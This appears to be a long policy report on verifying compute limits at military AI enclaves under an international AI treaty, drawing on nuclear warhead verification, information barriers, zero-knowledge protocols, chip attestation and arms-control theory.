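In 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative. According to a joint statement published by the IAEA (2001), it was meant to create a new system for verifying nuclear material released from the two countries' defence programmes. Shea, who headed the IAEA's office for the initiative, describes the work in *The Trilateral Initiative*. The participants first looked for an instrument that could take unrestricted readings without being able to detect classified information. They found none, so they put sensitive instruments behind a barrier and compared the readings with unclassified attributes.

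The object had to meet three criteria for plutonium. It had to contain plutonium, the plutonium had to have at least ten times as much of the isotope plutonium-239 as plutonium-240, and the plutonium's mass had to exceed an agreed minimum. Gamma-ray and neutron detectors measured these properties, and inspectors would see only whether the object had passed.

The participants chose to accept classified objects without trying to establish that they came from a warhead. They had considered verifying that each object was a warhead or a specified component, but this raised much greater security concerns. In 2002 their working group reported finding no technical problem that would prevent verification. By then the Bush and Putin governments had less interest in the project than their predecessors, and it ended before the method was used in a real inspection.

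The United Kingdom and Norway began building an information barrier together in 2007. Their report *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes a detector connected to a battery-powered electronic unit. The unit compares the energies of the detected gamma rays with those of the declared material, lights a green or red lamp, and deletes the data. Each country built a prototype from the joint design, and both worked in a June 2009 exercise with a mock weapon containing radioactive cobalt.

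The partners took longer to get the device working on real plutonium. They measured samples at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, improved the analysis, and tested it on standard samples in 2014, according to Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015). After seven years, the device could determine in a laboratory whether the ratio of two isotopes was above a threshold. The partners still considered it a challenge to interpret the device's results on an unknown object in a working facility.

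### Comparing a warhead with a trusted one

A lump of weapons-grade plutonium could pass an attribute test without being a warhead. A stricter method compares each object with a template, a warhead that inspectors already believe to be real. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) suggests picking the template at random from a deployed missile during a surprise visit, because a state that relies on its missiles for deterrence is unlikely to arm them with dummies. To trust the template, inspectors would still need to know where it has been since it was picked. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017), which tests another way to compare warheads, leaves open how to confirm that a template is real, because doing so requires classified knowledge of the stockpile.

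In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a comparison that never records the secret. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a claim is true without giving them any other information. Their physical version fires neutrons through an object at a row of detectors, tubes of gel in which neutrons create visible bubbles.

Suppose a detector collects 1,200 bubbles when nothing is in the way, and 400 when it stands behind part of the template. Before the inspection, the host secretly preloads that detector with the missing 800. If the inspected object is identical to the template, the detector collects another 400 and the total is 1,200. Apart from random noise, inspectors see that same total at every detector, which they could have predicted.

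A cheating host could preload detectors to match a fake. To prevent this, the host must first present a set of detectors for every object, including the template, and the inspector then decides at random which set goes with which object. With one template and one fake, the inspector has an even chance of pairing them wrongly and exposing the fraud. Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five. For larger groups, the host's chance of escaping detection in one round is at most:

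1/n + β × (1 − 1/n)

Here n is the number of objects, including the template, and β is the chance that noise hides a mismatch. With ten objects and β = 0.1, the host escapes detection at most 19% of the time.

*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) reports a test of the idea on patterns of aluminium and steel cubes. A pattern identical to the reference produced only the expected noise. The detectors clearly exposed three of the four altered patterns. The fourth, in which an aluminium cube replaced a steel one, was marginal because noise alone would produce a deviation that large about 1.3% of the time. The experiment used one angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material, so it supports the principle but doesn't show that the method would work on warheads.

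The protection also depends on the host's honesty. If the host presents a fake, the mismatch reveals some of the fake's features, which may deter cheating. According to *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena*, the method is not fully zero-knowledge and needs thorough security checks.

### The double trust problem

The host must be sure that an information barrier leaks nothing, and the inspector must be sure that its answer is true. Either side could get this assurance by building the device alone, but the other would then have no reason to trust it. Glaser, Barak and Goldston argue in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that barriers make inspection systems much more complex and make it difficult to assure either side. They therefore used detectors without electronics, which neither side can tamper with or read remotely.

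Britain and Norway kept the electronics but made them easy to check by using standard commercial parts in replaceable modules. Before a measurement, the inspector can ask the host to swap out any module, and the inspector can then take the removed one apart. After the measurement, the inspector can examine everything except the module that processed the data, which may still contain secrets.

Another safeguard is to test the barrier on something unclassified. American scientists once demonstrated a barrier to a Russian delegation by measuring two such plutonium samples with the readings visible. They then hid the readings, measured a real weapon component, and remeasured whichever sample the Russians chose. The Russians could see whether that sample gave the same result as before.

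Good equipment does not guarantee trust. In a 2010 exercise at a British nuclear weapons laboratory, the host would not explain how its containers were made. The Norwegian inspectors could not tell whether the host might fool the detector, and they left without a suitable inspection strategy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* reports that confusion and friction soon developed between the American and British teams in a separate exercise in 2010 and 2011.

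### Choosing the question and the data

For an enclave, the parties would first choose a question. "Is this model dangerous?" is the one they care about most, but it would be a poor choice. The inspecting side would have to write tests and keep them secret so that the host could not train the model to pass, and the host would then have to run secret foreign software on its most sensitive data. A count of operations needs no secret tests. In the running example, with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the question could be:

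*Has any model trained on the excluded chips received more than 10^26 operations of training in total, including training before it arrived?*

For a standard language model, a common rule of thumb gives the count:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens (the short pieces of text it learns from) takes about 9 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the threshold. The host could state the parameter and token counts in one line, but proving them takes far more data. The barrier would need the code, samples of the training data, and copies of the model saved at intervals. It would also need the records of both enclaves, because a state could train a model partly at one and partly at the other.

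Harack and colleagues describe how a host could prove such claims. They call their goal "verifiable confidential computing," in which a host keeps its computations secret from everyone else but can later prove exactly and completely what it did. They know of no existing system that achieves this but think existing hardware could approximate it.

Their method extends the cryptographic escrow they suggest for secret lists of sites. As the chips run, trusted hardware sends the inspecting side short codes that commit the host to its programs, inputs and outputs. The host keeps the original records.

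The trusted hardware could be in the chips or outside them. Some AI chips already support confidential computing, which keeps data hidden while a program processes it and lets an outsider confirm which program is running. Harack and colleagues cite a December 2024 example from OpenMined, which develops privacy tools, of using this technology to evaluate an AI system cooperatively. They also warn that NVIDIA did not design the version on its Hopper chips, such as the H100, to resist sophisticated physical attacks. A government that owns the building and the chips could attempt such attacks.

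The alternative is to attach recording devices to the network. Chips that work closely together exchange too much data to record it all, so the devices would cover only the traffic between larger groups. If the treaty had already divided the 5,000 chips into groups of 128, the slow links between groups would be the natural place to record. The devices would miss what happened inside each group, so inspectors would need other evidence of it.

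Harack and colleagues estimate that states could design, build and install outside devices in as little as several months of focused work. The British and Norwegian experience suggests it could take longer. Their information barrier took seven years to reach laboratory tests on plutonium standards, even though it only had to compare two isotopes.

### The sealed computer and its answer

The host then sends its records in encrypted form to a computer that neither side controls alone. Harack and colleagues propose using a neutral, mutually verified data centre, which the parties would build, maintain and guard together. There, a program that both sides have examined recalculates the short codes to confirm that the records are the originals, then runs the agreed test. Both sides receive the result, and the centre verifiably deletes the records.

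An intelligence agency would probably object to sending its models and data abroad, even encrypted. Someone who broke into the neutral centre could take the whole model and whatever intelligence it was trained on, whereas breaking into a warhead barrier might reveal only the composition of some plutonium.

The cap clause is also an obstacle, because transferring a one-terabyte model would take nine days under its limit on outgoing data. Couriers could instead carry encrypted drives and deliver the keys separately, but inspectors would then have to make sure that the drives went only to the centre.

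The parties could instead place a small sealed computer in a separate room at the edge of each enclave. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* discusses small clusters that both sides can physically secure. The host would guard the room, and the inspecting side would put its own seals and cameras on the machine. The two machines would exchange totals and the codes for each model, so a run split between the enclaves would count as one. Classified data would stay on the host's territory, but the host would have more opportunity to tamper, and an accused state could not ask an independent centre to repeat the test. As a compromise, the host could keep its encrypted records for a year and release them to a neutral centre only if the parties disputed an answer.

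The parties could treat the computer much like a warhead information barrier. They could buy ten identical machines and let the inspecting side choose two at random for the enclaves and four to take home and dismantle. The host would dismantle the remaining four. After use, the host would keep the storage drives, as Britain and Norway allowed the host to do with the module that held data.

Dismantling modern electronics can't reveal everything about them. Harack and colleagues consider it infeasible to verify the whole structure of a finished leading-edge chip, and methods that might do it would destroy the chip. They suggest using simpler chips, which the states could make together in an older type of factory. They also suggest installing three separate devices, one each from the host, the inspecting side and a third party, with an automatic alarm if the devices produce different codes,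 so a cheat would have to defeat all three in the same way.

Even the choice of hash function requires trust. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) presents a prototype for tracking warheads with commitments and zero-knowledge proofs. The prototype includes a Russian standard hash function, GOST, and a "dual-trust" method of combining hash functions, so neither side has to rely only on a function that the other trusts. It is only software and a simulation, but states could copy the approach for training records.

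Both sides would then run harmless training jobs with known compute totals. They could set the test threshold at 10^20 FLOP, which one server of eight H100s reaches in three and a half hours. Jobs below the threshold should pass and jobs above it should fail. If the parties then raised the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and changed nothing else, inspectors would have some reason to believe the results for classified jobs.

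Harack and colleagues describe a stricter arrangement in which the hardware encrypts a new model with keys from both sides. The host cannot use the model until it passes the test and the inspecting side releases its key. This would prevent the host from using a forbidden model, but it would also let a rival delay a military system by withholding its key. Few armed forces would accept that, especially in a crisis.

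For chips that travel with a headquarters, Harack and colleagues suggest data centres in shipping containers. Inspectors would check the container before it left for an undisclosed place, and monitoring devices would then report that nobody had opened it. If contact was lost for longer than an agreed time, the host would have to bring the container back for inspection. The main risk is that the monitoring signals could help an enemy locate the container.

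### Showing that the records are complete

An information barrier for warheads measures the warhead itself. Plutonium emits gamma rays whether or not the host cooperates, and inspectors can look for them. According to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026), AI verification "has no comparable signal to read", although computing power does leave a measurable footprint. An enclave's barrier analyses records, and a state could leave a forbidden run out of them. The enclave could then correctly pass every record it received and still miss that run.

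*Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore gives inspectors two separate tasks. They must verify that the declared work is what the host says it is, and that the chips did no undeclared work. For the second task, the sealed computer could compare the recorded jobs with the available chip-time, which is calculated from the number of chips established by the ledger and the visits. For example, 5,000 chips have 1.825 million chip-days in a year, and each chip-day has to be recorded as work, idle time or repairs.

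Some gaps in the records are inevitable. The Trilateral Initiative's working group assumed that a breakout involving about 1% of the monitored stock could be strategically important, and informally used that figure to decide how much to sample. One percent of the enclaves' chip-time is 18,250 chip-days, enough for about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. That is less than 2% of the higher training threshold but more than the lower one of 10^24 FLOP, so under the lower threshold an entire forbidden run could go unrecorded even if the records were 99% complete.

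The host could also account for every chip-day but describe training as something else. To find false descriptions, the sealed computer could repeat randomly chosen pieces of work and compare the results with the records. As in the neutron method, the host must commit to all its records before anyone chooses the sample.

At full speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take up 64% of the year's chip-time. If repeating a piece always exposed a false record, repeating five random pieces would have a 99.4% chance of catching the run. A run of 10^24 FLOP would take up only 0.64%, and the sealed computer would have to repeat about 470 pieces for 95% confidence. If each piece were an hour's work by a group of 128 chips, a sealed computer of the same size would need five hours to check for the larger run and almost 20 days for the smaller one.

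Real checks would be less certain, because AI chips do not always produce the same results from the same inputs. The test therefore needs some tolerance, and a cheating host could try to use that tolerance to hide violations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists detecting data and code designed to fool such checks as an open research problem.

With an information barrier, the sealed computer can still compare an enclave's power readings with its jobs, because the host can declare the jobs to that computer alone. The comparison is useful because the chips can't compute without drawing power, which makes power readings harder to fake than logs.

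The method still requires physical access, because inspectors must confirm that the recording devices cover every connection and that no unrecorded chips are present. Harack and colleagues note that AI chips often fail and that an inspector may have to watch repairs. At an enclave, watching repairs could mean escorted visits far more often than four times a year. The parties could reduce these visits by letting the host switch off a broken server and leave it sealed until the next scheduled visit.

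### How much repeated answers reveal

A yes-or-no answer contains at most one bit of information, but a series of answers can reveal a lot if the questioner is free to choose the questions. Suppose the inspecting side wants to know how many operations the enclaves performed last year, and the total lies between zero and 1.6 × 10^26. If the inspecting side first asks whether the total exceeded half of the maximum, then halves the remaining range with each question, ten answers will narrow the total to a range of about 1.5 × 10^23 operations. The treaty should therefore fix the question and the threshold in advance.

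Answers to a fixed question reveal much less. The average information in an answer, in bits, is:

H = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the probability of a fail that the inspecting side assigns before the test. If it thinks a pass and a fail are equally likely, the answer contains one bit. If it is already 99% sure of a pass, the answer contains only 0.08 bits on average, and 12 monthly answers contain less than one bit together. An honest state always passes, apart from errors, so the inspecting side learns almost nothing it did not already expect. The neutron method protects a warhead's design in the same way.

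The number of bits disclosed is a poor measure of harm, though. A single answer to "Did the enclaves run at full power last night?" could reveal as much as a detailed power trace. Monthly answers about a training threshold are much safer than daily answers about activity. They should arrive on a fixed date whatever the result, because a rival could learn something from a delay. Each answer should also cover both enclaves together, so that nobody can tell which site was busier.

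Harack and colleagues also warn that when the inspecting side supplies some of the data for a test, it can design that data so that the answer exposes another secret. The host could prevent this by accepting only random numbers for choosing samples from the inspecting side.

Repeated tests also produce false alarms. An honest state with a 1% chance of failing each monthly test by mistake has an 11% chance of failing at least once in a year. Repeating a failed test, and raising an alarm only after a second failure, would reduce this to about 0.1% if the errors were independent. But if a single test catches 90% of violations, a rule requiring two failures would catch only 81%. The parties would have to agree on how to balance false alarms against missed violations before the first test, since a state that had just failed one would want looser rules.

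## Hardware attestation that reports only total compute

In attestation, a chip or an attached device issues a cryptographically signed statement about its identity, state or use. If an enclave's chips counted their own operations, the statement might report only that the excluded chips performed 1.2 × 10^25 operations this quarter. The parties could then check the cap clause's yearly limit of 5 × 10^25 operations directly, instead of estimating the total from a power meter. An information barrier has to read the enclave's job records before it can give inspectors a pass or a fail, but this method would not require any device to read them.

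### From a key in the chip to a signed report

The manufacturer first puts a private key, a long secret number, into each chip at the factory. The chip signs messages with this key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm which chip signed a message and that nobody has changed it since. NVIDIA already fuses such keys into the H100, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 mechanisms for governing AI through its hardware. The chip's owner must not be able to read the private key, because an owner who copied it could sign false reports on any computer.

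A genuine signature proves little if the owner has replaced the firmware, the low-level software that runs the chip and writes the message. To guard against this, secure boot checks the firmware when the chip starts and lets it run only if it carries an approved signature. The H100 also has this feature, but owners can often switch secure boot off. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats it as the one feature that on-chip verification cannot do without, and suggests ways to show that it has stayed on. Treaty firmware could remove the option to disable it, although manufacturers who tried this in the past left weaknesses. The chip could also have a counter that can only go up, and does so whenever the chip runs without approved firmware. If the counter had gone up, an inspector would know that the chip's reports were incomplete.

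The chip also needs an operation counter. The H100 already has counters, designed for debugging, that track floating-point operations, memory accesses and traffic with other chips. Ansari judges them the cheapest basis for a meter but the weakest against a determined cheat, because firmware interfaces can access them. A treaty counter should have no reset. It should count each number format separately so that the parties can convert the figures using the treaty's rule.

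At the end of each quarter, the inspecting side supplies a fresh random number. The firmware combines it with the chip's serial number and the number of operations the chip has performed since the last report, and the chip signs the result. The random number stops the host from resubmitting an old report. At the running example's rate, FP8 at 50% utilisation, a chip that ran continuously for 90 days would report about 7.7 × 10^21 operations.

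The host might still withhold a busy chip's report. The ledger lists every serial number, so the inspecting side can require one report per chip, and numbering the reports in sequence would reveal any that were missing. But AI chips often break down, and a broken chip cannot sign a report. The treaty could count any chip that stops reporting as having run at full speed since its last report. For 100 broken chips, this would add at most 7.7 × 10^23 operations in a quarter, or about 1.5% of the yearly limit.

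### Adding the reports together

Separate reports from 5,000 chips would give a rival far more information than it needs. For example, if 1,000 chips had nearly identical counts, a rival could infer that they probably worked on one job. The Internet Engineering Task Force's architecture for remote attestation, which *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) summarises, separates the roles of attester, verifier and relying party. At an enclave, the chips would be the attesters and the treaty's governments would be the relying parties. If both sides trusted the verifier, the governments would never need to see reports from individual chips.

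The sealed computers that run pass-or-fail tests at the edge of each enclave could be the verifiers. They would check every signature, compare the serial numbers with the ledger, add up the counts, sign one national total and delete the rest.

Cryptographers also have a method that hides the individual counts from the computer that adds them. Every pair of chips agrees on a random number, which one chip adds to its count and the other subtracts. Suppose chips A, B and C have counts of 12, 30 and 25, and every sum wraps around at 100, as the hours on a clock wrap around at 12. A and B share the number 41, A and C share 77, and B and C share 58.

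| Chip | Count | Calculation | Number it sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 12 + 41 + 77 = 130 | 30 |
| B | 30 | 30 − 41 + 58 = 47 | 47 |
| C | 25 | 25 − 77 − 58 = −110 | 90 |

The numbers sent add up to 167, which wraps around to 67, the true total. No one can work out a chip's count from the number it sends alone. A real system would wrap around at a number far larger than any possible total. If one chip fails to send its number, the random numbers no longer cancel, so the system needs a way to recover, such as having the other chips disclose the random numbers they shared with the missing one.

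Because the disguised reports look random, they could also carry hidden messages that the host's security officers could not detect. The officers can check a single total by eye, so only the total should leave the enclaves, on paper if the host prefers. The disguised reports should go no further than the sealed computers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* similarly suggests that hosts physically limit how much data monitoring devices can send out.

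### What changes in the total reveal

A rival can still use a series of totals, like power readings, to tell when an agency's workload rises, and weekly totals would date the rise more precisely than quarterly ones.

Totals for overlapping sets of chips can also reveal how much compute one part of an enclave used. Suppose 320 chips arrive during a quarter, and the treaty requires one total for the old chips and another for all of them. Subtracting the first total from the second gives the compute used by the new chips, which the host may have bought for a particular programme. The treaty should therefore require a single figure covering all excluded chips at both enclaves, delivered on a fixed date like the pass-or-fail answers.

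Rounding hides small changes. If the sealed computers rounded each quarter's figure up to the next multiple of 10^24, each report could take one of about 39 values and would contain at most 5.3 bits of information. Steps of 5 × 10^24 would reduce this to eight values, or three bits, but could overstate a year's work by nearly 2 × 10^25, or 40% of the yearly limit. The computers can keep these errors from adding up each quarter by rounding the running total since the treaty began.

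The host could hide a quarter of low use by running meaningless jobs, as it could with a power meter. But under a limit on operations, those jobs would use up an allowance that the host might need later.

### What a quarterly total can rule out

At the assumed rate, the most that the chips in the running example can do in 90 days is:

5,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second × 7.776 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 3.85 × 10^25 FLOP

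If the signed total is no higher than this, the chips did not complete a run of 10^26 FLOP within the quarter, whatever they were doing. Even if better software raised utilisation to 90%, the chips could reach only 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP.

An accurate chip count alone would establish that much. The signed totals become useful when inspectors add them up across quarters, since a run can continue from one quarter into the next. Three quarters at full speed come to 1.15 × 10^26, so three reports that each look harmless could together cover a forbidden run.

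A large sum does not prove a violation either. A total of 1.15 × 10^26 could be one forbidden run or 11,500 permitted runs of 10^22 FLOP. It could also involve no training at all, since answering analysts' queries uses operations too. But the inspecting side can calculate the most training that any one model could have received:

U = m + Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Qₙ

Here m is the compute already used to train the enclaves' most heavily trained model when counting starts, including training done elsewhere. Q₁ to Qₙ are the quarterly totals since then. If the state later imports a more heavily trained model, m has to rise to match. As long as U stays below the threshold of 10^26 FLOP, no model can have passed it. The next table gives U in units of 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold is 10.

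| Time since counting began | Full speed, m = 0 | Full speed, imported model with m = 6 | Work spread evenly at the yearly limit, m = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 3.85 | 9.85 | 1.23 |
| Two quarters | 7.69 | 13.69 | 2.47 |
| Three quarters | 11.54 | 17.54 | 3.70 |

Even a state that obeys the yearly limit would reach the threshold after about two years, because U never falls on its own. The host therefore needs a way to lower U, such as the pass-or-fail analysis of training records. If that analysis confirms that no model has received more than 10^25 FLOP, counting can restart with m at 10^25.

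The records test has to come well before U reaches the threshold, because inspectors learn of a quarter's work only when the quarter is over. In that time the chips could add another 3.85 × 10^25. A test is therefore due as soon as:

U + 3.85 × 10^25 ≥ 10^26

This happens when U reaches 6.15 × 10^25. A rule for the cap clause might read as follows:

*On the last day of every 90-day period, the state shall deliver one signed total for all excluded chips. If U has reached 6.15 × 10^25 operations, the chips shall not start another period's work until the state has passed a records test.*

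Starting from 10^25, a state that spread its work evenly at the yearly limit would need a records test every five quarters. If the inspecting side planned for 90% utilisation, the test would come every two quarters. Either schedule is less intrusive than monthly testing, but the host would have to keep its records for longer. The records would also have to add up to the signed total, which makes it harder to leave out a forbidden run.

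The yearly limit applies to any period of 365 days, but quarterly totals cannot show the compute used in a period that starts or ends mid-quarter. The chips could send signed daily counts to the sealed computers, which would keep the counts private. Each quarterly report would then also include a yes or no on whether compute use in any 365-day period had exceeded the limit.

This method fails if the threshold is 10^24 FLOP, because the state would have to use less than 3% of its chips' capacity to keep a quarter's total below that figure.

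### Six layers of verification

An enclave's operations can be counted inside the chip or estimated from outside it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* includes both approaches among six largely independent layers of verification. In principle, each layer could check compliance alone if fully developed, so a state using several could tolerate the failure of one.

| Layer | Evidence | Use at an enclave |
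|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed counts or logs | Most direct count, but depends on the chip's design |
| Devices on network links | Samples of data passing between chips or servers | Works with existing chips, but handles secret data |
| Analogue sensors | Power, heat and similar readings | Gives only a rough count |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Staff need safe contact with inspectors |
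| Staff interviews | Answers that conflict or reveal a breach | Secrecy limits the questions |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted signals, cyber operations | Needs no consent from the host |

The same framework divides verification into four tasks: confirming that declared work was what the host claimed, that it followed the rules, that the known chips did no undeclared work, and that no large stock of hidden chips exists. A cheating state would exploit whichever task the inspectors perform worst. A signed total helps reveal undeclared work on the known chips but doesn't help find hidden ones, so the parties still need the ledger and the inspectors at the gate.

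The layers that rely on people need little new technology. The published credits for GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini list between 85 and 712 core contributors, and a state would struggle to keep a forbidden project secret among that many people. But a military could use a smaller, carefully vetted team, and AI may reduce the number of engineers it needs.

### Counting on the chip or outside it

A counter inside the chip measures computation most directly, but the same chip then does the secret work and attests to it. Security features in high-performance chips have a mixed record. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for confidential computing and for verifying what a machine is running. Manufacturers can fix some flaws with new firmware, but they usually cannot repair the hardware.

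*Verifying International Agreements on AI* calculates that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. At that price, the 5,000 chips in the running example would cost $150 million, so a treaty could require new chips at enclaves long before it could require them everywhere.

Devices on network links work regardless of who made the chips, and engineers can add some versions to existing servers. But network traffic is a poor measure of total operations, because a chip can perform many operations while exchanging little data with others. The devices also couldn't store all the traffic for long. Links between individual chips carry terabytes a second and links between servers about 100 gigabytes, so a one-terabyte drive on a single link would fill in ten seconds or less. The devices would have to record random samples instead, and nobody yet knows how to confirm from such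 samples that a cluster ran only its declared work. The host would also object that the devices handle pieces of its models and data, unlike a counter, which handles only a number.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes a "guarantee processor", a small separate processor that takes measurements from the AI chip and signs a certificate for its owner. An enclosure around it would reveal or resist tampering. The processor could be simple and open source, so both sides could examine it much more thoroughly than they could an AI chip.

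Engineers could plug a guarantee processor into a spare server slot or build it into a replacement network card. The slot is easier to use, but a skilled host might find it easier to feed false readings to a device there. Data going to other servers has to pass through the network card, so a device there would get more reliable readings. One existing prototype measures power at high resolution. Petrie and Aarne recommend combining several kinds of measurement, because a cheating host would have to falsify all of them consistently.

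For reports about past use, they consider it enough if tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find later. The four escorted visits a year in the running example would let inspectors look for it. Only guarantees about future use require a mechanism that permanently disables a chip after tampering. Armed forces would have good reason to refuse such a mechanism, since a false alarm could destroy working computers in a war.

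### How close the hardware is

Ansari classes on-chip metering as needing research and development, meaning it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. Ansari cites a 2024 estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, which would take another four years to spread widely. By the time of Ansari's assessment in April 2026, the 18 months had roughly passed without a product.

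Several parts of the system already exist. Companies sell chips with built-in keys, secure boot and signed reports, mainly to protect cloud customers' data. Petrie and Aarne describe work by Mithril Security and EQTY Lab on software that produces a credible record of how a model was trained. The UK AI Security Institute has used confidential computing in a pilot of AI safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) finds that current technology provides, or nearly provides, several functions governance would need, but that full governance built into the chip is not yet available for most hardware.

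Those products mostly protect against outsiders and dishonest cloud operators, not against a host government with physical access to the chips. Ansari reports that current versions for AI chips also cannot cover a job spread across several chips. That limitation matters less when reporting only total compute, because each chip can count its own operations.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in guarantee hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier development. Changing the leading designs would take one to four years, and the old chips would then take 2.7 to 3.9 years to become obsolete. For military use, the design time matters most, because an enclave could install the new chips without waiting for the rest of the world to replace its old ones. Adding devices to existing chips might be faster. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About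 AI Development* judged in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years.

Two American bills aim to curb chip smuggling, but neither requires chips to count operations, as news reports describe them. In 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act, which would have the Commerce Department introduce location verification for advanced AI chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Manufacturers would also have to share credible information about chips diverted to restricted buyers. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, on the news site Mangalorean.com, describes a separate bill that would pay whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines collected in successful export cases.

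Location verification could still help a treaty indirectly. Ansari describes a method in which servers at known places send a chip a cryptographic challenge, and the time it takes to reply limits how far it can be from them. This method and a signed compute total both rely on the chip's private key, so a law that led manufacturers to protect keys better would improve both.

But chips that reveal their location would be unwelcome at a secret site. In the opinion article *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, Hoefer (2025) argues that tracking features would be open to manipulation and could broadcast sensitive locations. A signed total of compute avoids much of this problem because it needs no live outside connection.

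### Whether each military would accept the devices

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator pointed to American calls for tracking features in exported chips. NVIDIA denied that its chips have backdoors. The dispute concerned commercial sales, and China's armed forces would presumably be at least as suspicious of an American chip that signed reports for the United States.

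The inspecting side worries instead that the count might be false. If an American enclave used NVIDIA chips, China would have to accept a count from hardware that an American company designed. The United States would have the same problem with a Chinese enclave that used Huawei chips. If the Chinese enclave used NVIDIA chips instead, the United States would find the count more credible, but China would have more reason to fear espionage.

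Ansari argues that a government could physically alter individual chips, but that altering thousands would be economically implausible. To hide a tenth of the work on 5,000 chips, a state would have to tamper with about 500. If the tampering left visible evidence, inspectors who opened a random sample of servers would probably find some of the altered chips. A flaw introduced during design or manufacture is more dangerous because it could affect every chip in a production run. Ansari therefore recommends trying to make tampering detectable, as the IAEA does, rather than impossible.

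The parties could depend less on chip makers by agreeing on one simple external meter, publishing its design and dismantling random samples, as they would with the sealed computers. Petrie and Aarne suggest that some of the logic could run on programmable chips with a regular structure, in which hidden changes may be easier to detect. But an external meter would have to infer the number of operations from power, traffic or memory, so the parties would give up some accuracy to get a device that both could examine.

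They would also have to decide who approves firmware updates. The manufacturer normally does, which would let a company in one country change the meter. Petrie and Aarne propose that a device accept an update only if enough of the agreed parties authorise it. For an enclave, this could mean requiring signatures from both the host and the inspecting side. The inspecting side could then delay an urgent security fix and leave the host's computers exposed. To prevent this, the treaty could let the host install such a fix immediately, provided it counted the affected chips as working at full speed until the inspecting side approved the fix.

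A treaty that relied on NVIDIA's security features could no longer meter China's military compute if the military switched to domestic chips. Ansari cites one assessment that China's chip manufacturing is "generations behind" in key areas and another that its chips are approaching parity with recent Western designs. Huawei has developed or announced its own version of confidential computing. In a game-theoretic model that Ansari describes, very strict export controls could speed up this switch. The treaty would do better to specify what a meter must count and how both sides may test it, and let each state choose its own chips.

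Countries that make no advanced chips would depend on a foreign supplier whatever the treaty specified. Some already worry about American dominance and what Ansari calls "AI protectionism". They would have particular reason to object if the meter could also switch the chips off. In one proposal that Ansari reviews, a chip falls to 1% of its performance when its licence expires. A meter for military enclaves should not be able to switch chips off or slow them down, and any party should be able to confirm this by taking a meter apart.

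## How far an exclusion can be narrowed before states refuse

Every check on an enclave reveals something to the inspecting side, so each added check gives the host state another reason to stay outside the treaty. No government has said how much inspection of its military AI it would tolerate, so any estimate of the limit has to rely on theory, past negotiations over other weapons, and what the US and Chinese governments have said about AI in general.

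### When no level of monitoring suits both sides

Arming is expensive, so rivals should gain by agreeing to arm less, yet they seldom agree. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states refuse to let inspectors go everywhere because the inspectors would learn things that help their own government in a war or an arms race. They find the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because a state can always prove its honesty by allowing such inspections.

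A deal therefore needs enough monitoring to deter cheating, but not so much that it endangers the monitored state. Sometimes even the least monitoring that would deter cheating would endanger that state, and then no deal is possible.

Coe and Vaynman express this in a model in which the host can try to arm secretly in each period. It has no reason to try if:

δ × [λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × G − k

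τ is the chance that monitoring detects an attempt, λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds within the period, and k is what the attempt costs. G is what the host gains from success, compared with what it gets if the other side catches and punishes it. S is what the two sides together save by having a deal instead of an arms race or a war. The discount factor δ, slightly below 1, makes future gains count for less. The left side of the formula is the most the host can lose by cheating, multiplied by the chance that the other side finds out, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

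Monitoring has an upper limit because an inspecting side that learns enough may do better by attacking or racing ahead than by keeping the deal, and it cannot credibly promise to ignore what it has seen. Without this problem, a deal is always possible in the model, however tempting it is to cheat.

The conflict is worse when the forbidden activity is small, quick or similar to permitted work, and when the site holds other secrets. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing nuclear material, which takes large and distinctive plants, with a ban on turning that material into weapons, which a state could do at many military bases. An enclave is a large industrial site, like the plants that produce nuclear material. But a forbidden training run looks much like permitted work, and the site holds many other secrets, so on balance inspecting an enclave is closer to enforcing the ban on making weapons.

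Coe and Vaynman's historical cases mostly fit the theory. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could easily see it. They could not agree on limits for armies or aircraft, which would have required inspectors. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how low its stocks of war material had fallen. A state might likewise keep inspectors out of its enclaves to hide how far behind its military AI is.

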